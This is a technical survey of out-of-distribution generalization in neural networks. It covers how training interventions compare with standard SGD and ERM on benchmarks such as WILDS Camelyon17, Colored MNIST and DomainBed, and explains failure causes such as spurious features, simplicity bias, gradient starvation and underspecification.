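# Out-of-distribution generalization in neural networks: how much training interventions improve on standard SGD

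## Distribution shift, standard SGD and what counts as an intervention

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a trained model to predict correctly on data that differ systematically from its training data. Most neural networks learn through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce its average error on small batches of training examples. A network trained this way usually does well on new examples from the same source but tends to do worse on examples from another hospital, another camera or a later year. Researchers have proposed many changes to training to reduce this drop in accuracy, and anyone choosing among them needs to know how much accuracy each one adds over standard SGD.

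*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes a tumour classification task. Its images come from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. These are the slides in Camelyon17, a set of 1,000, on which pathologists had marked the tumours. The researchers cut them into about 450,000 small patches, and the network classifies each patch by whether its centre contains tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing scores 50%. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth is used to choose settings, and the fifth, whose patches looked the most distinctive, is the test. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their tissue.

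Over ten training runs with different random seeds, the network averaged 93.2% on unused patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital, a drop of 22.9 percentage points. To test whether the fifth hospital's slides are just harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, roughly three times the standard error of the difference, so the shift accounts for much of the drop. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, three methods designed for shifted data, recovered none of it, averaging 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% at the fifth hospital.

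More recent results on the same slides look better. *PhaseAT* (2026) introduces a training method that raised accuracy by 7.8 points, from 77.9% to 85.7%, averaged over five experiments that each held out a different hospital. But the accuracy of standard training in those experiments ranged from 67.2% to 84.6% depending on the hospital. In *HypCBC* (2026), standard training reached 94.0% at the WILDS test hospital, almost 24 points above PhaseAT's baseline for the same hospital. That difference is about three times PhaseAT's gain. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a similar spread within a single study. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one, so a reported gain means little without its baseline.

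Larger models have not removed the problem. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images, with ordinary convolutional networks. The foundation models performed better on new domains but still lost accuracy when the test data no longer resembled the training data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives a possible reason, citing an evaluation of ten such models by de Jong and colleagues in which the internal features of all but one could be used to identify a slide's medical centre with 93–99% accuracy.

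### Empirical risk and the SGD update

Let $x$ be an input, such as a patch, and $y$ its label. Training examples come from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ over pairs $(x,y)$, and test examples come from $P_{\text{test}}$. Data from $P_{\text{train}}$ are in-distribution (ID), including examples that the network was not trained on. If $P_{\text{test}}$ differs from $P_{\text{train}}$, data from $P_{\text{test}}$ are out-of-distribution (OOD).

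A network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ turns $x$ into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The population risk under a distribution $P$ is the expected loss on a fresh example:

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. The empirical risk replaces it with the average over the $n$ training examples:

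$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing $\theta$ to make $\hat{R}(\theta)$ small. More patches from the same three hospitals bring $\hat{R}$ closer to the population risk under $P_{\text{train}}$, but the user cares about the risk under $P_{\text{test}}$, which is not in the formula.

SGD is the usual way to carry out ERM. At step $t$ it takes a random mini-batch $B_t$ of training examples and updates the weights:

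$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the current weights, $|B_t|$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ points in the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so the update subtracts it to reduce the loss. Training starts from some $\theta_0$, often random numbers. For the tumour classifier, Koh and colleagues used batches of 32 patches and a learning rate of 0.001, with two common additions to SGD. Momentum, set to 0.9, steps along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone, and $L_2$-regularization pulls the weights towards zero.

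### Two meanings of "standard SGD"

In papers, "standard SGD" can refer to either the training objective or the optimizer. The objective is plain ERM, with nothing aimed at distribution shift. The optimizer is the update above, with or without momentum, as opposed to a rule such as Adam. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, using running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient.

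Many baselines are standard only in the first sense. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a widely used test suite for methods that target shift, and trained every model with Adam, including the ERM baseline (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). In WILDS, the baseline uses SGD with momentum on the tumour slides but Adam on a set of wildlife photographs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) lists SGD for two of its five domain-shift datasets and Adam for the other three.

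The mix does little harm for most interventions, provided that the baseline and the new method share an optimizer, because the difference between them is then a gain over ERM. It matters a good deal when the optimizer is itself the intervention, or when someone wants to apply a gain measured under Adam to a network trained with plain SGD. Below, ERM refers to the objective, and the optimizer is named separately.

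### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The shift in the hospital slides is mostly of this kind, since a different stain changes the colours of a patch but not whether it contains tumour.

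In a subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. Each group is a domain, meaning a subset of the data collected under one condition, such as one hospital, camera or drawing style. If domain $d$ has distribution $P_d$ and makes up a share $q_d$ of the data, the whole distribution is the mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$, and only the shares $q_d$ change. One WILDS task is to detect toxic online comments, with groups defined by the demographic identities that a comment mentions. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy would be well below average on a test set made up mostly of that group, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy for this kind of shift.

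A concept shift changes the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$. Colored MNIST is a toy example made of handwritten digits in two classes, with each digit printed in one of two colours. Colour usually agrees with the label in training but usually disagrees with it in the test domain, so it is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not under the shift. The digit's shape is a core feature because it predicts the label equally well in both domains.

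Real datasets mix these kinds of shift. In a WILDS task on satellite images, the model trains on images from before 2013, is tested on images from 2016 onwards, and is scored on the region of the world where it does worst, so inputs and proportions change together.

### Domain generalization and its neighbours

Domain generalization means training on several labelled domains and testing on a domain never seen in training. In the tumour task, for example, a model trains on data from three hospitals and is tested on data from a new one. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat the domains as random draws from a wider population and define the goal as low expected risk over that population. A safety-critical system might instead need low risk in the worst domain.

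Their analysis gives a sense of how little three hospitals can guarantee. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1, they bound the expected risk on new domains by the training loss plus several terms. Two of the terms measure the flexibility of the model class. Two others reflect sampling error:

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

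where the bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Extra patches shrink the first of these and leave the second untouched. With $n=3$ and $\delta=0.05$ the second comes to about 2.4, for a loss that cannot exceed 1, so the bound is empty. It is a worst-case guarantee and real networks can do far better than it promises, but it does explain why the number of domains can matter more than the number of examples.

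Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalization because the learner also has unlabelled data from the test domain. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) uses the same slides, with labelled patches from the three training hospitals and unlabelled patches from the fifth. The unlabelled patches helped in choosing when to stop training. Test loss averaged 0.39 above that of the best possible checkpoint when they were used, compared with 1.66 when the choice relied on the training hospitals alone. Domain generalization methods don't have this extra data, so their results should not be ranked together with domain adaptation results. Test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts to a small amount of unlabelled test data, also counts as domain adaptation.

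Unlike OOD generalization, OOD detection aims to flag unusual inputs. Work on it often concerns classes absent from training, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls semantic shift. A detector could succeed at the fifth hospital by marking every slide as unfamiliar, whereas a classifier has to get the diagnosis right.

### Five places to intervene

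A training intervention is any change to the training procedure made without labels from the test distribution. Moving a labelled slide from the fifth hospital into the training set therefore does not count, even though it added 11.9 points. The SGD update shows where the changes can go:

- Data: alter the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that enter the batch, for example by recolouring patches to imitate other stains or by blending two images that share a label.
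- Loss: alter what the gradient is a gradient of. CORAL adds a penalty when the network's features have different means and covariances in different training domains. IRM adds one when different domains would need different final classifiers. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst domain instead of the average.
- Optimizer: alter the rule that turns gradients into steps.
- Weights: alter which $\theta$ becomes the final model, for example by averaging the weights from several points in training.
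- Starting point: replace a random $\theta_0$ with weights from earlier training on a larger dataset.

A method can change more than one of these at once, which may not be clear from its name. On the toxic comments, CORAL and IRM beat ERM by about ten points in worst-group accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to their implementation of the two methods, which also drew more examples from the minority group, and not to the penalties the methods are named after.

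### Why no method wins on every shift

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed a case in which the core feature cannot be identified from the pooled training data. They used two versions of Colored MNIST, each with two training domains. When the domains are pooled, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. In the first version, shape is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the second version, which the researchers call MCOLOR, colour is the core feature and agrees 85% of the time in every domain, while shape is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 70% in the other. Both versions have the same pooled joint distribution of shape, colour and label. The researchers then tested on a domain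 where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Domain labels in training? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM relies on colour because colour is the better predictor in training, but relying on it is a mistake in only one of the two worlds. EIIL, which guesses the domains from the errors of an ERM model, scores 52.7 points higher than ERM in the first world and 62.3 points lower in the second. Testing only on ordinary Colored MNIST would show a very large improvement. Lin and colleagues also proved more generally that, for data pooled from several domains, there is another process that generates the same distribution with different core features. IRM did well in both worlds because it was also given the domain of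 each example.

Even with domain labels and unlimited data, the core features can be impossible to identify if the spurious features behave the same way in every training domain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this for a linear model with Gaussian data in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. A few very different domains can be more useful than many similar ones.

In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a still broader limit. Their learner sees the correct label of every input in some finite region and must then label all remaining inputs correctly. For any number of candidate rules above two and any region size, some region of that size makes the learner fail for some rule. To see why, suppose there are three candidate rules, two possible labels and infinitely many inputs. At least two of the rules must agree on each input, so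 some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. A learner trained only on those inputs, however many it sees, cannot tell that pair apart, and whichever rule it picks, the other might have been the true one.

Every method therefore needs an assumption about what stays the same between training and test. Stain augmentation assumes that colour carries no information needed for diagnosis. CORAL assumes that good features have similar statistics in every hospital, which could fail if one hospital sees sicker patients. ERM assumes that training and test data share a distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that none of these assumptions can be tested in advance, because the training data by definition excludes the test domain.

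## Why networks trained by SGD lose accuracy on shifted data

Networks trained by SGD can fail under shift even when the training data contain everything they need. A classifier that tells cows from camels, for example, could rely on the animal's shape alone, which always gives the right answer. But in the training photographs most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network tends to use the background as well and loses accuracy when cows appear on sand. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why this happens on tasks where the core feature (shape, in this example) predicts every label and is no harder to learn than the spurious one (background).

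### A worked example with two features

Their simplest case has only two features, and a variant with a larger spurious feature shows the problem at the first training step. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature $x_c$ equals $y$. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $2y$ in 90% of the examples (the majority) and $-2y$ in the other 10% (the minority). A linear classifier computes $f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts the sign of $f$, so it is right whenever $yf$ is positive. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

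$$\Delta w = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}\,y\,x\right].$$

The fraction is each example's weight in the update. It is close to 1 for examples the classifier gets badly wrong and close to 0 for those it gets right with confidence.

When both weights are zero, the fraction is 0.5 for every example. The core weight then grows at rate $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the spurious weight at rate $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2) = 0.8$. After one step, $yf$ is $0.5\eta + 1.6\eta = 2.1\eta$ for the majority and $0.5\eta - 1.6\eta = -1.1\eta$ for the minority. The classifier gets every minority example wrong, so its accuracy is 90% on the training distribution and would be 10% on a test set with the proportions reversed. The core feature alone would give 100% on both.

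Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a statistical skew. The majority dominates the average gradient because it has more examples. To test for this skew in neural networks without other causes of failure, they made two copies of each image in a set, one where a spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which changed the proportions without adding new images. Networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

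### What longer training changes

In the worked example, more training helps. The table shows gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. Its last column gives the size that a reversed spurious feature must exceed to cause an error.

| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core | Size needed for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
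| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 24 |

At the ninth step, the classifier labels the minority examples correctly, by a very small margin. From then on it makes no errors on the reversed test set, but a test set with larger spurious values can still cause errors. Training a thousand times longer only doubles how large the spurious values can get before it makes errors.

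The weights move toward the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. This solution has the smallest weights that give $yf \geq 1$ on every example, which requires $w_c + 2w_s \geq 1$ for the majority and $w_c - 2w_s \geq 1$ for the minority. Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the smallest solution is $w_c = 1$, $w_s = 0$, which uses only the core feature. These conditions do not depend on the 90% and 10% proportions of the two groups.

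Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this solution for any data that a linear classifier can separate. The weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the example, the remainder includes a spurious weight of $\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 9 \approx 0.55$, the point at which the majority and the minority pull on it equally hard. This weight never shrinks to zero. It only matters less and less as the core weight grows with $\log t$. If the majority's share is $p$, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the spurious feature's contribution relative to the core feature's falls no slower than on the order of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}/\ln t$, so a stronger correlation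 takes longer to wear off.

The training loss falls as $1/t$, so it can be almost zero long before the direction of the weights has settled. Stopping as soon as the loss looks flat may therefore leave the network relying on the spurious feature more than it would after longer training. Experiments in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) suggest that varying the step size during training could make the direction settle faster, perhaps in nonlinear networks too. Training longer or varying the step size helps only if the maximum-margin solution does not use the spurious feature.

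### When the maximum-margin solution uses the spurious feature

Suppose that in the minority examples the core feature is $4y$ instead of $y$. The core feature alone still classifies every example correctly, but the conditions are now $w_c + 2w_s \geq 1$ and $4w_c - 2w_s \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that meet them are $w_c = 0.4$ and $w_s = 0.3$. A test example whose core feature is $y$ and whose spurious feature is $-2y$ then has $yf = 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so it is misclassified, and training for longer will not correct the error.

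Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. It arises when the minority is easier to fit than the whole dataset, which seems to be common. They measured the smallest weight norm a linear classifier needed to separate sets of digit images, and found that it grew with the number of images. They suspect this is because larger sets include more of the rare, hard examples. If so, the minority has few hard examples, and the classifier with the smallest weight norm uses the spurious feature for the majority and fits the minority separately.

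Let $\kappa$ be the norm needed to fit the minority with core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data with them. For a spurious feature of size 1, and leaving out some small terms, the maximum-margin solution satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\leq\; w_s \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the feature then lowers $yf$ by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example where $yf$ was 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, so $yf$ falls by at most 0.5 and the same example is still classified correctly.

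To isolate this effect, the researchers fitted maximum-margin classifiers to digit images with an added spurious feature. These classifiers depend on where the training points lie, not on how often each one occurs, so statistical skew can be ruled out as a cause. Accuracy with the feature reversed still fell steadily as the feature's correlation with the training labels rose. Because the maximum-margin solution does not depend on frequency, giving the minority more weight does not change it, although doing so can offset a statistical skew in a linear model.

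Geometric skew can also appear when a feature is unrelated to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet on photographs of cats and dogs, tinting 99.9% of them bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. Accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when every test image was greenish. They attribute the drop to the difference between the two colour channels, which contains a copy of the image whose sign depends on the tint. A pattern in that difference that separates cats from dogs in bluish images therefore gives the opposite answer in greenish ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

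### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, a straight boundary is enough for either feature, but in real images the spurious feature may be much simpler than the core one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Simplicity bias is the tendency of SGD and its variants to find models that use the simplest features.

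One of their datasets has 50 features, each of which predicts every label. For one feature, a single threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. The researchers trained several types of network and then shuffled the values of chosen features across examples. Shuffling the single-threshold feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. When they removed the single-threshold feature and retrained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy, so neither network capacity nor the amount of data had kept them from learning those features before.

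Four standard convolutional networks, including a ResNet, showed the same pattern on images of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. They used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks trained with SGD used only the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. On this dataset, the bias therefore lowered ID accuracy too, by about five points.

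These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data also tend to be the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations lacked a general definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports worse results for groups that are more complex for the model, even when the groups are balanced.

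### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, in which one feature can stop another from being learned, follows from the fraction in the update rule. In the worked example with a learning rate of 1, the weight of each majority example falls from 0.50 to 0.11 after one step because the spurious feature already classifies it well. The push on the core weight therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.17, even though the core feature is as informative as before.

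Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a definition for very wide networks, whose output is almost linear in their weights. In this setting a feature is a direction in weight space, its strength $s_i$ measures how much the training outputs change along that direction, and the response $z_i^*$ is how much the trained network uses it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

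$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger leads the network to use $j$ less. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the examples they affect.

They also showed this in a small experiment, training a network with 500 hidden units on two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Training for longer, adding weight decay or dropout, or switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. This is consistent with the result of Soudry and colleagues, which concerns linear models. In a deep network, a wide margin in the hidden layers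 can coexist with a narrow one in the input.

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. This discourages extreme confidence, so examples that one feature already classifies well keep contributing to the gradient. The penalty restored the curved boundary. On Colored MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The researchers chose hyperparameters on the test domain (oracle selection), so the 44.7-point gain was measured under favourable conditions.

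Further tests suggest that spectral decoupling worked by making the network less confident in predictions based on colour, so that the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. On images with the digit erased and the colour reversed, the networks trained with ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. But the ERM network's predictions were almost certain, which kept shape from outweighing colour when the digit was present.

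On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points. This version used separately tuned settings for each hair colour, so some of the gain may come from treating the classes differently.

### Underspecification

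D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way can differ widely under shift, whereas the causes described so far would lead them to make similar mistakes. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that have about the same ID accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of these models the user gets.

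One study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. It then tested the copies on corrupted versions of the images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test set | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
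| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ImageNet, and ID accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do well. But all the copies lost a lot of accuracy on pixelated images, 56 points on average, so underspecification explains the differences between the copies much better than it explains the drop.

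Pretraining on more data did not remove the variation between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from one pretrained starting point. Its ImageNet accuracy varied by only 0.1 points, but its accuracy on low-contrast images had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. They also found that ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set.

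### Telling the causes apart

Shuffling the suspected spurious feature across test examples, as Shah and colleagues did, shows whether a trained network depends on it. If accuracy stays the same, something other than that feature is causing the drop in accuracy on shifted data.

A network that uses a spurious feature may still have learned the core feature but given it too little weight. To test for this with a linear probe, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier on its internal features, using labelled examples from the shifted distribution. High accuracy means the internal features contain the information but the network's own final layer uses it poorly. Because this probe uses OOD labels, it is a diagnostic rather than a training intervention.

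A probe on the last hidden layer can miss information that earlier layers contain. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) compared probes at different depths. The best earlier layer beat the last one by 16.8 points for ResNets on Colored MNIST, but by only 1.1 points for vision transformers.

If probes fail at every depth, the network has probably not learned the core feature in a usable form. Retraining without the spurious feature then shows whether the network could have learned it. If accuracy is high after retraining, simplicity bias or gradient starvation is a likely cause of the original failure. If accuracy stays low, the core feature may be too hard to learn from the available data.

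Researchers can separate the two skews by duplicating minority examples until the groups are the same size and then retraining, which removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric one. If the network still depends on the spurious feature, fitting a maximum-margin classifier to its frozen features can show whether their geometry favours that feature.

Detecting underspecification requires comparing several training runs. D'Amour and colleagues retrain a network with new seeds, confirm that in-distribution accuracy barely changes, and then test whether accuracy on shifted data varies more between runs than chance would produce. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, the probability of a spread that large arising by chance was about 0.002. On ordinary ImageNet images it was 0.203, which is consistent with chance. A network can have several causes of accuracy loss at once, so evidence of one does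 not rule out the others.

### When the training data lack the information

No retraining scheme can recover information that the data never contained. If the worked example had no minority examples, every example would push the core and spurious weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so that ratio would hold however long training lasted. Accuracy would then be 0% if the spurious feature were reversed at test time. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a similar case, a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by following the arrows. A method that makes the network learn both would help, but as with the pooled Colored MNIST data, nothing in the book shows which to trust.

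In other cases the core feature is too weak to determine the label. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, a classifier that ignores the ink will lose some ID accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemic forecasting. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 5% in the second. More early case counts would not help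 to choose between them, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

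## Choosing the shifted test sets

A test set should change the thing that the intervention targets. Stain augmentation should be tested on slides from a hospital that stains its tissue differently, and a method that gives rare groups more weight should be tested on those groups. Success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another. Koh and colleagues cite networks that perform well on artificially corrupted photographs but not on photographs from a new dataset, and a method that made networks more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

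The shift must also reduce a standard model's accuracy, or a training intervention has no lost accuracy to recover. Koh and colleagues left several real shifts out of WILDS for this reason, including street scenes from new locations and product reviews from later years.

### Building Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST suits methods that try to ignore a spurious feature, because its makers control exactly how often that feature is right. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They start from grey images of handwritten digits and take each one through four steps:

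1. Give the image a preliminary label $\tilde y$, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label $y$.
3. Copy $y$ into a colour code, then flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

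Step 2 limits what a colour-blind classifier can achieve. The shape of a digit reveals at most $\tilde y$, and nothing in the shape shows whether the label was flipped. Predicting $\tilde y$ is right with probability 0.75, and predicting the opposite is right with probability 0.25. A classifier that predicts $\tilde y$ on a share $q$ of the images has an expected accuracy of

$$0.75q + 0.25(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5q,$$

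which reaches its maximum of 75% at $q = 1$.

The label noise also makes colour a better predictor than shape in the pooled training data, where colour is right 85% of the time. Colour and shape predict different labels in $0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.15 = 32.5\%$ of the images, and colour is right in about 65% of those. The best rule for the training domains is therefore to always follow colour, which gives 85% accuracy there and 10% in the test domain.

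Over ten runs, the ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues averaged 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. No rule can be expected to exceed 85% on new images from the training domains, so the network had probably memorized some of the flipped labels. The network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling. A test score well above 75% requires predicting against the colour, which nothing in the training data favours, so test labels have probably influenced any model that scores that high.

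The published baseline uses ERM but not plain SGD. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original setup used Adam with batches of 25,000 images, half the training set.

DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn, but only the split that holds out the domain with reversed colours tests reliance on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM scored 10.0% on that domain and 72.7% and 73.2% on the other two. When the reversed domain is part of the training data, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so using colour does little to reduce ERM's training loss. The average over the three splits, 52.0%, is not close to any of the three scores, so a tester should report the reversed domain separately.

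Passing this test does not show why a method works. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that make each label's features look alike in every domain could in principle do equally well, because the mix of digits never changes. Those methods would fail if the mix changed.

### The other DomainBed datasets

In the other six datasets, the domains differ in how the images look but probably not in which label is correct. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, trained on the rest, tested on the held-out domain, and averaged the results. They used Adam throughout, with a small network for the digits and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for everything else.

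Rotated MNIST turns digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. ERM scored about 99% when tested on each of the four middle angles, but 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75, which are outside the range of training angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out rotating the training images because that would bring the test angle into training. They also gave each angle its own digits, because the usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, which lets a network train on the digits used to test it.

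PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet change the style of the image, for example from photographs to sketches or clip art. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations.

Accuracy depends heavily on which domain is held out. On PACS, ERM scored 97.8% on photographs and 77.9% on cartoons. On DomainNet, it scored 60.6% on photographs and 12.8% on quick line drawings. Photographs were also the easiest held-out domain in Office-Home. They may be easier to classify, but the network had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, so photographs were not new to it even when they were held out.

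Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question how realistic some of these tests are, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a further criticism, that many datasets in DomainBed and WILDS do not test reliance on spurious features.

### WILDS

The WILDS datasets come from practical tasks, and each has a documented gap between ID and OOD performance under ERM. The size of the gap depends on how ID performance is measured. Testing on unused data from the training domains is easy, but the test domain may contain harder examples, which would widen the gap even without a shift. A mixed comparison avoids this problem by keeping the test examples fixed and moving some data from the test distribution into training, as in the experiment with one slide from the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues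 used mixed comparisons for four of the ten headline gaps.

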